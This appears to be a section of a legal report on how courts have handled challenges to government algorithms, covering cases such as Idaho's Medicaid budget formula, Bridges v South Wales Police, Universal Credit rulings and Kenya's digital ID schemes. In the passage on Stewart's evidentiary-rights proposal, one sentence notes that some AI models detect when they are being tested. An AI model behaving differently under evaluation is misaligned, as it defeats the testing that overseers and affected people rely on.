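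Judge Elena Liberatori ruled in September 2022 that Buenos Aires had introduced its facial recognition system without properly protecting people's rights. An appeal court agreed in April 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it met a series of requirements, according to *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023) by CELS, a human rights organisation that had joined ODIA's lawsuit. Costa says in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* that the appeal ruling overlooked how the city bought the software and the secrecy surrounding it. A court was still due to examine the system in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*.

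### The records behind Idaho's care budgets

The claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* learned much more about how a system worked than those in the other cases. They were adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community with care paid for by Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Each year the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare limited what it would spend on each of them. An assessor recorded the person's needs, and a program used the assessment to calculate the limit. For a claimant known as K.C., the program started from a fixed $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

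When budgets fell in 2011, the claimants sued. The court first stopped the cuts because the department's letters did not explain them. An injunction restored the old budgets, and the court later extended it to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people, without needing to know whether the formula was any good.

The claimants' lawyers then investigated the formula. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of those left, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733.

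The court wrote that 66% of the original sample had gone unused, but the unused share of all 3,512 records was 79%. The court's figure fits the unused share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first round of discards.

The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. The department's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented. Officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but they had never checked the actual number. When staff could still reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62% of the ones they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the overall error rate, since people whose budgets were too low had more reason to ask for a review, but it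 is far too high for a reliable formula.

The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. One manager testified that the department had always planned regular tests but stopped them on legal advice during the lawsuit, so the lawsuit was part of the reason people remained subject to an untested formula.

In Idaho, part of each assessment came from a commercial questionnaire, and its publisher feared that copies would hurt sales and let people prepare their answers. The department refused to allow the booklet at appeal hearings, although a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill held that this violated due process. He proposed releasing only the pages a person needed, under an order restricting their use. In Houston, by contrast, Smith had left the trade secrets protected and concluded that the policy had to be overturned.

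Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He gave the department 90 days to work out a plan with the claimants' lawyers to improve the formula and test it regularly. He also awarded the claimants about $400,000 in legal fees. The department objected to paying for the claimants' investigation of the formula, but Winmill considered that work crucial to their success.

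### Source code without a lawsuit over the decision

Claimants can also try to get the code through freedom of information law. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, requested the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts accepted its refusal. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had to give Civio access to the code.

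The ruling concerned access to information, so the court did not decide whether BOSCO wrongly denied people the discount, and the program could keep running. Civio had first asked for the code seven years earlier, in 2018. That is too long for someone who has just lost a discount, but once code is released, it can help everyone who sues later.

### Whether ignorance helps claimants

SyRI and Houston suggest that a claimant may be better off if the judge knows little about the system. When a government has to justify an intrusion, or give people a fair chance to answer its evidence, its refusal to explain the system is a reason to rule against it. Full disclosure might have helped the government in SyRI by showing that the system's indicators were sensible.

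Secrecy can also defeat a claim. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, at sentencing. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the case, could not examine how the program had weighed his answers, but the court upheld its use, in part because the score did not decide the sentence on its own. A government may therefore be able to keep its software secret and still win if it presents the software as one factor among many.

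*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines 168 legal cases about algorithms, including some against private companies. Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart acknowledges that this difference does not show that access causes success. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and strong cases are more likely to get disclosure.

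The categories are also broad. Claimants who could infer a pattern from a system's results counted as having partial access, and a $50,000 settlement counted as success. Stewart classified everything alone. The only win classified as without access was in California, where a benefits system was abandoned because of public pressure, so SyRI must either count as partial access or fall outside the sample.

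Stewart proposes "evidentiary rights". A person harmed by an automated decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could change their own details up to 50 times and see whether the result changed, without seeing the code. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71, and the employer then has to explain why her score changed.

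This would have helped the Arkansas care recipients, who could have found out which answers had reduced their care hours. It would have helped Houston's teachers less, because their scores depended on thousands of other people's data. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests, which addresses the Dutch state's worry about evasion. But SyRI's risk reports usually stayed hidden, so few of the people named in them would have known to ask for a test. An organisation could also make its software behave better during tests, and some AI models already detect when they are being tested.

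A judge's ignorance of the system does the most harm after the claimant wins. The Hague court could require more transparency and independent checks, but it could not say which indicators were unfair or how many false alarms were too many. The Houston settlement would let the district dismiss teachers over their scores again if the teachers could test the calculation, even if the scores were still a poor measure of teaching. In Idaho, by contrast, the evidence pointed to specific fixes, such as better records, fair coverage of every region and a yearly recalculation.

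### Experts who work for the court

Judges can get help understanding the software. US federal courts, for instance, can appoint a neutral expert, who could examine a secret fraud model without publishing it. The Hague court's account of the proceedings mentions no such expert, although one could have told the court whether SyRI was the simple decision tree the state described.

Private examination prevents the claimant from challenging evidence that only the expert has seen. Winmill quoted an earlier appeals ruling that using undisclosed information violates due process "because of the risk of error". A court could reduce the problem by admitting an expert for each side under a duty of confidentiality, but a poor claimant may not be able to afford one.

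Experts can also disagree, as the two sides' experts did in Idaho over how to correct the formula. Winmill could have held a hearing to decide between them, but he thought it would be expensive and that an agreed formula would be far better than one the court imposed, so he sent the parties to negotiate. They reached a settlement in 2016 that required a new system. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group with an oversight role in the settlement, says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the state has still not put a fair one in place. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps a judge manage a complicated case, to speed up the work.

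## What must be wrong before a judge will act?

Judges ask whether a public body broke the law, not whether its software works. A claimant who can prove that a system is often wrong therefore still needs a legal ground. Houston's teachers, for example, could not win by arguing that their scores were inaccurate. But a claimant with a strong legal ground may need to prove very little about the system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that the force was using facial recognition unlawfully, although it did not find that the software was biased or made too many mistakes.

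### The main grounds

The simplest ground is that the public body had no legal authority for what it did. Robodebt had this defect because no legislation let officials treat averaged income as proof of a debt.

A body with the necessary power can still lose if it skipped a step the law required. The Arkansas department lost because its public notice left out the formula, and a Kenyan court objected that the government had launched Huduma Namba, a digital identity scheme, without a data protection impact assessment. The judge only has to decide whether the law required the step and whether the body took it.

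Fair notice is a separate requirement, owed to the person affected rather than to the public. Courts ask whether people learned enough about a decision to contest it before they lost something they had a right to. Ethel Jacobs won her challenge to the Arkansas department's letter on this ground.

In privacy cases, English judges ask four questions. Is the government's aim important enough to justify limiting a basic right? Does the measure help to achieve that aim? Would a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community? SyRI failed the Dutch version of the fair balance test.

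Discrimination is usually harder to prove. A claimant has to show that the body treated people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, or that a neutral-looking rule put one group at a disadvantage which the body cannot justify. Either way, the claimant will probably need results broken down by group, which the agency may never have collected. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) also points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that most discrimination statutes cover only listed characteristics, but software can sort people by unrelated ones. If a benefits agency's software picked out people who filled in their forms late at night, it might treat them very unfairly without breaking any discrimination law. The claimant in Bridges avoided some of these difficulties by relying on a duty to look for discrimination, so he did not have to prove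 that any had occurred.

The last ground, irrationality, comes closest to a complaint that the system is simply bad. In English law, a decision is irrational if it falls outside the range of reasonable decisions open to the public body, or if the reasoning behind it contains a serious error. Judges rarely find a decision irrational. Idaho's care budgets failed a comparable test under US due process law, but only after the claimants' lawyers had shown that the department discarded most of its data.

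### Bridges and the cameras in Cardiff

South Wales Police began its trial of live facial recognition in 2017. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles at busy places and large events. The software found each face in the video, converted its features into numbers and compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If a face was similar enough to one on the watchlist, the software raised an alert. An officer then compared the pictures and could send colleagues to speak to the person. The system almost immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who did not match. Over about 50 deployments, it may have scanned 500,000 faces.

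Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had caught him on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition the following March. Because of the automatic deletion, nobody could check. The police accepted his account for practical reasons and did not dispute his standing. If they had insisted on proof, he might have failed on standing, as the two writers in the SyRI case did.

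The High Court rejected his whole claim in September 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted three of them.

The first was that the cameras interfered with his private life in a way that was not "in accordance with the law". By this stage, everyone agreed that the police had the power to use facial recognition. But a power that affects private life also needs published rules, clear enough that its use does not depend on the wishes of the officer in charge. The judges found that the rules in South Wales did not settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One category on the watchlist was "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. On location, the documents mostly described the kinds of events where the police had already tried the cameras.

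The judges said that a force's own published policies could be enough to fill these gaps without Parliament, but they declined to draft those policies themselves.

Bridges lost his second argument, that the intrusion was disproportionate. His lawyers wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone who had walked past the cameras, not just on him. The judges thought the effect on each person was negligible and that it "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". This makes mass surveillance hard to challenge, since its effect on any one person is often tiny. The judges accepted that the effect on everyone might count in a challenge to a general policy, but they treated Bridges's complaint as being about two particular days.

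The third argument, about the data protection impact assessment, succeeded more or less automatically, because the police had written the assessment on the assumption that they were respecting privacy rights. The fourth, about a missing policy document, failed. The law requiring that document came into force after both deployments, and the police had since improved theirs.

The fifth argument relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court agreed with Bridges that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, though he did not claim that it was biased.

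The police's evidence on this point came from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 (72%) were false. Among alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, though the officer noted that many of the women's false alerts involved two watchlist faces with very generic features. Since 98.5% of the false alerts were for people he classed as "white north European", he concluded that he had seen no racial bias. The judges replied that this meant little without knowing the ethnic mix of the people who had walked past. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people outside that group, which would be a worryingly high number if one passer-by in 200 belonged to an ethnic minority, but a low one if one in ten did.

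The software's maker would not release its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges said this was understandable but did not excuse the police from checking for bias themselves. Having an officer check each alert did not excuse them either, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

The 72% error rate mattered to the result only as background to the argument about bias. The police would probably have won with just as many false alerts if they had published clear rules and tested for bias.

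### How live facial recognition came back

The court granted only a declaration, which stated that the force's use of the cameras had been unlawful on both dates and "on an ongoing basis", and that the force had breached its duties on impact assessment and equality. Both sides had agreed that no other remedy was needed. They could not agree on the declaration's wording, so the judges chose the version the police had proposed.

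Tomlinson (2020), in *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called this case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. But South Wales Police later resumed live facial recognition under rewritten policies, and the Metropolitan Police in London now uses it on a much larger scale.

In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. In June 2026 the force announced it would put dozens of cameras on street furniture in central London by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported in October that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December.

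Parliament has still not passed an Act dedicated to facial recognition. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) quotes the director of Liberty, which supported Bridges, as saying that the government has committed to a legal framework and that the police should pause until it exists. Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, also challenged the Metropolitan Police in the High Court, but their case has not stopped the force from using the cameras. They argued that its policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras, which was one of the two faults the appeal judges had found in South Wales.

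Permanent cameras may be easier to challenge as disproportionate than the vans in Cardiff. A fixed network looks more like a general policy, so a court might consider its effect on everyone who walks past.

### Two rulings on one monthly calculation

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. Software calculates each award over monthly assessment periods that run from the date of the person's first claim. It gets wage figures from employers' reports to the tax authority and counts wages in the period in which the person receives them. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of four single mothers for whom this method produced strange results.

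One of them, Danielle Johnson, worked in a school canteen for £472 a month. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. If the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, her pay arrived early and fell into the previous period. The software then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

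This mattered because of the work allowance, the amount a parent could earn before the benefit started to fall. In 2018 it was £192 a month for someone in Johnson's position, and each pound above that reduced the benefit by 63p. Her maximum award was about £950. Using these figures, her awards for the spring of 2018 work out as follows:

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
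| 28 February to 30 March | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| 31 March to 29 April | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |
| An ordinary period | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |

She got £1,426.24 over the two periods, £120.96 less than the £1,547.20 she would have received over two ordinary ones. She could not use her allowance for the period without wages because she had no pay to set it against. This happened four times in 2018 and cost her about £484 in total.

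The swings also harmed other claimants. Erin Barrett received more than £900 for some periods and £55 for another, fell behind with her rent and used food banks. Claire Woods was reluctant to accept a promotion because receiving the higher salary twice in one period would have reduced her award to nothing.

The software was applying the regulations correctly. The High Court had read them more flexibly, but Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment on appeal, accepted the government's reading. She then asked whether a reasonable minister could have left the problem unsolved. The government said that an automated system needed simple rules, that changing the software would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting each case by hand would take an hour and a half. Rose replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable, so officials could change the program to detect an early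 payday and move the payment to the right period. They had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The problem may have affected 85,000 people, and it discouraged work, which Universal Credit was supposed to encourage. She concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix it, and the other two judges agreed. The court made a declaration and left the solution to the government.

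Sharon Pantellerisco had a similar problem and lost much more money. As the Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) explains, she worked 16 hours a week as a paid carer for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. A benefit cap limited her to £1,666.67 a month unless she earned enough in the assessment period. The threshold was 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, converted to a monthly figure:

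16 × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23

She worked exactly those hours. But her employer paid her every four weeks, so in most periods the software counted only £525.44, and she missed the threshold by £43.79. The cap then cost her about £490 in each of eleven months a year. That is roughly £5,400 a year, about eleven times what Johnson lost.

A High Court judge followed the Johnson ruling and found this irrational too. The government appealed and won. Lord Justice Underhill, who had also heard Johnson's case, called the similarity between the two cases "superficial".

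His main reason was that the two problems needed different solutions. Johnson's employer paid her monthly, as the designers of Universal Credit expected, and an accident of the calendar put some of her wages in the wrong month. Moving them back would have changed the scheme very little. Pantellerisco's pay followed a cycle that did not fit monthly periods. To help her, the government would have had to count money she had not yet received, or go back to a threshold based on hours worked, which ministers had deliberately abandoned. Judges are especially reluctant to overturn such choices in social and economic policy, and both Houses of Parliament had approved these regulations.

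The evidence was also better in Johnson, where the judges could see for themselves how a fix would work. In Pantellerisco, the only specific fix the claimant's lawyers set out was the return to counting hours. An official warned that any change would have to account for fluctuating pay and people with several jobs. She gave few details, but the court accepted that the risk was real. It also noted that some claimants could avoid the problem by working slightly more or changing employer, as Pantellerisco eventually did, though it recognised that many could not.

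The distinction makes legal sense, but it means the size of the harm did not decide the outcome. A claimant who wants a court to find an automated rule irrational should probably put as much effort into designing a narrow, workable correction as into proving the harm.

### Whether procedural rulings only produce paperwork

Most successful claims so far have been about procedure, and critics can reasonably ask what they achieved. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a commentary from a group of barristers, called the result "a narrow victory". The police had to write better rules and look into bias, but the ruling did not limit how many faces they could scan. After Ethel Jacobs won, Arkansas rewrote its letters but kept its formula. On this view, courts mainly make governments complete the required paperwork, and a well-advised agency that does so can run a harmful system for years.

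One reply is that judges are much better at assessing procedure than software. In Bridges, a computer scientist and a manager from the software company disagreed about whether the training data ruled out bias. The judges said it was not their role to decide who was right, but they could still conclude with confidence that the police had not tried to find out whether the software was biased.

The Court of Appeal also defended the value of procedure in itself, reasoning that good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and make public bodies accountable whatever the outcome. The equality duty grew out of the inquiry into the police's handling of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Parliament wanted public bodies to consider how a policy would affect different groups before adopting it.

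A required procedure achieves more if it makes an agency discover something. Officials can write criteria for a watchlist without gathering evidence, but testing for bias requires data and may produce an answer they don't want. A duty to test also gives a police force a good reason to refuse software whose maker will not allow independent tests.

Even then, the equality duty requires a public body only to take the test results seriously, and the body decides how much weight to give them. A police force that found its software misidentified women more often than men could consider the matter carefully and keep using the software, though someone could still sue it for the discrimination itself.

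## What exactly does the order switch off?

South Wales Police could bring back live facial recognition after losing to Edward Bridges because the court had declared its past conduct unlawful but had not banned the technology. Courts have power over people and over legal acts such as decisions, regulations and contracts, but not directly over software. When a judge orders an agency to stop using an algorithm, someone there has to work out which functions the order covers and disable them. Anything the order leaves out can continue. In October 2021, for example, Kenya's High Court cancelled the launch of a national identity card but did not order the government to delete the database behind it.

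### What an order can act on

A court may overturn a single decision, such as Deanna Amato's debt in the Robodebt litigation, and leave the method that produced it in place. If it cancels the rule that authorises a system, the agency loses its legal basis for using the system on anyone. It can also forbid a particular use. The Arkansas judge barred the state from setting care hours with the formula but did not order officials to destroy the program, so they could probably still have tested it on old records. Or a court can order officials to complete a step, such as an impact assessment, before they continue.

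An order against a contract can stop several systems at once. In June 2026 a Kenyan judge suspended a partnership between the national transport authority and a group of companies led by Pesa Print (Gichigi, 2026, *Court suspends NTSA, Pesa Print smart driving licence deal*). The companies were to supply smart driving licences and an automated system for traffic fines, so the order froze both. The judge did not need to know how the fines software worked, but an order like this might not cover a new contract with a different supplier.

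Vendors often run the software themselves. Under US federal rules, an injunction binds the agency, its officers and employees, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them, which will usually include the vendor. The judge must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, which can be difficult with software. If the order names a program, the agency might replace it with a similar one, but a broader ban on "automated assessment" may also cover spreadsheets that nobody challenged.

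The main types of order leave different things running:

| Order | What the court does | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Quashing | Cancels a decision or rule | The software and its data, for any purpose with a separate legal basis |
| Injunction | Forbids a use or requires a step | Any use the order does not mention, and sometimes the same use on people outside the case |
| Declaration | States that the agency broke the law | Everything, until the agency changes it |
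| Conditional permission | Lets the system continue if the agency meets certain conditions | Everything the conditions allow |
| Delayed effect | Finds a rule unlawful but leaves it in force for a time | The whole system until the deadline, sometimes within limits |

The wording of an order can matter more than its type. The SyRI and Bridges cases both ended in declarations, but the SyRI declaration removed the legal basis for the system, while the one in Bridges dealt only with the police's conduct.

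### Kenya's register of everyone

Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number", was the popular name for Kenya's National Integrated Identity Management System. A law passed in late 2018 authorised it as a single database of personal information about every citizen and foreign resident, each of whom would have a unique number. According to Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems*, registration was at first compulsory, and the government proposed requiring it for access to public services after 12 December 2021.

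The system was an identity register that did not score people or predict who might commit fraud. The main dangers were that someone would steal or misuse the data, and that people without the right documents would lose access to services. A court order that bars officials from using a predictive model prevents new harmful predictions, but if an order only stops officials from issuing cards, the fingerprints already in the database can still be stolen or misused.

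Three organisations challenged the register in February 2019. One was the Nubian Rights Forum, which argued that many members of Kenya's Nubian minority had no identity cards or birth certificates and would fall further behind. Parliament had passed the register's provisions in a bill that amended many unrelated laws, and Kenya had no data protection act at the time. The organisations asked the High Court to suspend the provisions and halt the register until it decided the case. By then officials were running a pilot in 15 counties, and in March they started collecting data across the country.

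### The interim orders of April 2019

On 1 April 2019, in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney-General & 6 others*, three judges of the High Court of Kenya refused to halt the register. They reasoned that the public had an interest in its privacy, but also in efficient registration and in not wasting money the state had already spent. They therefore considered each part of the scheme separately.

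They suspended the parts of the law that let officials collect DNA and GPS coordinates. They allowed officials to go on collecting everything else, but until the case ended the government could not:

- force anyone to take part,
- set a deadline for registering,
- make registration a condition of any public service, or
- share the data with any other agency or person.

These interim orders stopped the coercion but left the software running. By the government's own account, they required little change, because its lawyers had already promised that it would not collect DNA or GPS coordinates and had told the court that no service or deadline depended on registration. But a court order is easier to enforce than a promise by a government's lawyers, and anyone turned away from a clinic for lack of a number could now point to a specific breach.

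The obvious weakness of the orders was that officials kept adding people to the register every week while the case continued. By the time the judges reached a final decision, they would be ruling on a very large body of existing data.

### The conditional ruling of January 2020

The same court gave its final judgment on 30 January 2020. According to Privacy International, it held that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was "intrusive and unnecessary" and violated the right to privacy. It accepted that the state needed other biometric data to identify people. It also found that the legal safeguards were inadequate and that the government had apparently rushed the system.

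The judges still let the register go ahead, on condition that the government put in place "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act during the case, and it had come into force on 25 November 2019. The judges also wanted the Act put into practice, so they directed officials not to process the data until it was in operation.

The court did not say how to establish that the government had met the condition. Officials did not have to show the judges the new rules, so they decided for themselves whether they had met it. In October 2020 the government published two sets of regulations for the register. The first Data Commissioner, who heads the office that enforces the Act, took up her post on 16 November. Two days later the interior minister announced the rollout of the Huduma Card, the identity card linked to the register.

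Katiba Institute, which litigates on Kenya's constitution, thought the government had moved too early, without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment. On 24 November, the institute and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai filed a new case. The condition had no built-in check, so the work of enforcing it fell to the register's opponents.

### The ruling of October 2021

Ghai's own data was in the register, but he lost at the outset because he had neither complained first to the Data Commissioner, as the Data Protection Act allowed, nor asked the court to excuse him from doing so. Katiba Institute had no data in the register and so could not complain to the commissioner, which meant it could go straight to court in the public interest.

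In *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), the Kenyan government argued that it did not owe anyone an impact assessment because it had finished collecting the data in bulk before the Act came into force. Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court rejected this argument. He held that the Act gave effect to a right to privacy that the constitution already protected, so it also covered data that officials had collected earlier. The state "chose to put the cart before the horse" by building the register before there was a law to protect it, and had to accept the consequences.

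Katiba Institute had asked for three orders, and on 14 October 2021 Ngaah granted two. He quashed the decision of 18 November 2020 to roll out the cards and ordered the government to carry out an impact assessment before processing the data and issuing cards.

Almost eleven months after the launch, the judge cancelled it but refused the third order, which would have prohibited the rollout. He wrote that, because so much time had passed, it was "not clear whether it is still on or has been concluded". He also thought that the first two orders made a ban unnecessary. He could have asked the government for a sworn statement on whether officials were still handing out cards, which would have taken a few days.

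Officials said in September 2021 that they had already issued more than 10 million cards and spent 10 billion shillings (about US$90 million), according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The Kenyan press reported that the ruling made these cards invalid, but Ngaah did not order the government to recall them or delete the data.

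A different case could have affected the register much more. Another panel, with Ngaah presiding, had struck down 23 laws, including the one that created Huduma Namba, because the National Assembly passed them without involving the Senate. That ruling removed the legal basis of the entire register without the claimants having to prove anything about privacy. But the Court of Appeal suspended the ruling while the government appealed, according to The Standard's *Court of Appeal suspends decision by High Court that nullified 23 laws*.

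### The government asks for a stay

The government also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend Ngaah's order so that it could keep issuing cards without an assessment. The court refused in March 2022, as The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reported. The judges said that the government was already complying with the order, so they had nothing left to suspend, and that no stay could "undo what has already been done". The newspaper put the cost of the project at 10.6 billion shillings.

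Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* confirms that the ministry carried out the assessment but had not published it when the analysis appeared. Ngaah had not told it to publish. The Forum expected the rollout to resume because the assessment was the only obstacle. Instead, the scheme faded, and the government that took office in 2022 replaced it. The ruling probably contributed by delaying the cards until after the change of government, but it did not require anyone to abandon the project.

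The High Court went much further against a private company that had skipped the same step. In May 2025 it ordered the foundation behind Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, the judge also held that people had not validly consented, because the company had offered them cryptocurrency. Kenyans lost little from the deletion order because the scans had no official function. Deleting a national register would be much more drastic, and Katiba Institute's 2020 application did not ask for it.

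Issuing documents quickly may also help a government in court. In July 2026, two Kenyans asked the High Court to suspend electronic vehicle logbooks, partly on data protection grounds. *Bid to halt NTSA e-logbook rollout lands in court* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that the judge declined to treat the request as urgent and noted that officials had already begun issuing the logbooks. She still listed the request for a hearing six days later.

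### Why the Maisha Namba halts did not last

Maisha Namba, the successor to Huduma Namba, has a similar purpose but a new name and a new card. The Data Protection Act applied to both, but Ngaah had ordered an assessment only for Huduma Cards, before the government issued them. Katiba Institute therefore needed a new case to stop Maisha cards.

In December 2023 Justice John Chigiti halted the new scheme. Katiba Institute again complained that the government had not done an impact assessment, and the judge found that the institute had an arguable case, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Rollout of New Digital IDs*. The halt was much broader than the April 2019 orders. It covered the physical card, the digital ID, the personal number and the population register, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

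While the order was in force, Kenyans could not get new or replacement identity cards. Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction* reports that 600,000 applications were waiting when Chigiti lifted the order in February 2024. He moved the case to the court's constitutional division without deciding whether the scheme was lawful.

On 25 July 2024 another judge, Lawrence Mugambi, stopped the rollout again in a case brought by the rights group Haki na Sheria. Officials had just announced a mass biometric enrolment campaign. Mugambi reasoned that the damage would be hard to undo if the scheme later turned out to be unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*.

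Mugambi changed his mind 18 days later. The government told him that about 1.2 million people were waiting for identity cards and that some could lose job opportunities. He decided that a longer halt would not be in the public interest, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on*. The constitutional challenge was still pending. *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the government was still rolling out Maisha Namba in July 2026 and had reached 1.7 million cards.

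The two halts covered far more of the system than the 2019 orders had, which made them hard to sustain. A judge could have tried a narrower order, such as one that let officials print cards but kept the new population register switched off. Whether that was possible depended on how the government had built the system. When an agency ties a disputed new function to a service everyone needs, it is much harder for a court to switch off only that function.

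### Two German police laws

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse were using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the US company Palantir. It searches several police databases at once and shows officers connections between people, places and events that they might otherwise miss. Hamburg had also passed a law allowing such a system, but its police had not yet started using one.

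The court found that both laws violated people's right to control information about themselves. The laws let the police analyse data to prevent future crimes without a sufficiently specific reason to expect one, and they set few limits on which data or methods officers could use. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but left Hesse's in force until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

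In the meantime, Hesse's police could run this type of analysis only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes were likely to follow. They had to write down their reasons each time and leave out information from the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, such as bugging homes and tapping phones.

The different treatment makes sense because striking down Hamburg's provision disrupted nothing, while Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year, and the court accepted that the power could be important to their work. However, this approach favors the state that started using an unlawful system over the one that waited. The conditions reduced that advantage by ending the broadest uses immediately. Kenya's judges had also attached a condition in January 2020, but the German court set a date when the permission would expire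 even if no one went back to court.

The ruling concerned only analysis aimed at preventing future crimes. Each law also allowed the police to analyse data to avert a specific danger, such as a threat to someone's life, and the court left that power in place. Hesse passed a replacement provision in the summer of 2023, before the deadline, and its police kept the platform.

### A declaration about prison risk scores

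Canada's Supreme Court left even more in place in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Each tool converted information that staff entered about a prisoner into a score, which could affect the prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Researchers had developed the tools mainly with non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

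Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty. It had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without finding out whether the concern was justified. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the scores were wrong.

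The court's only remedy was a declaration that the service had breached its duty, so staff could still score prisoners, including Ewert. The majority explained that to comply, the service had to research whether the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners and, depending on the results, might have to change them or stop using them on those prisoners. But the court set no deadline for the research.

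A declaration made sense because the judges did not know whether the tools were accurate. If the tools were accurate, a ban would have removed useful evidence from parole decisions, and staff might have relied on their own impressions, which could be more biased. But after 18 years of inaction there was good reason to expect further delay, so the court could also have set a deadline for the research and suspended the scores for Indigenous prisoners if the service missed it.

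### Who the order covers

An order may stop a system completely but only for a few people, as the first Arkansas order did. Idaho's injunction eventually covered everyone in the care programme, because the court let the claimants sue on behalf of the whole group. Quashing a rule usually goes further, because the rule then no longer applies to anyone.

A final judgment can also settle an issue for people outside the case. Ngaah treated the January 2020 ruling on Huduma Namba as a judgment *in rem*, which binds everyone, not only the original parties. The government therefore could not argue again that the Data Protection Act did not apply to the register.

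Some federal judges in the United States used to issue "universal" injunctions, which forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone, even if only a few people have sued. The Supreme Court ended most of these in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), after three federal judges had issued nationwide blocks on President Trump's executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the country. The court held, six to three, that universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given federal judges. It traced those powers to a 1789 statute and to the practice of English courts at that time, where it found no comparable orders. It did not decide whether the executive order was lawful.

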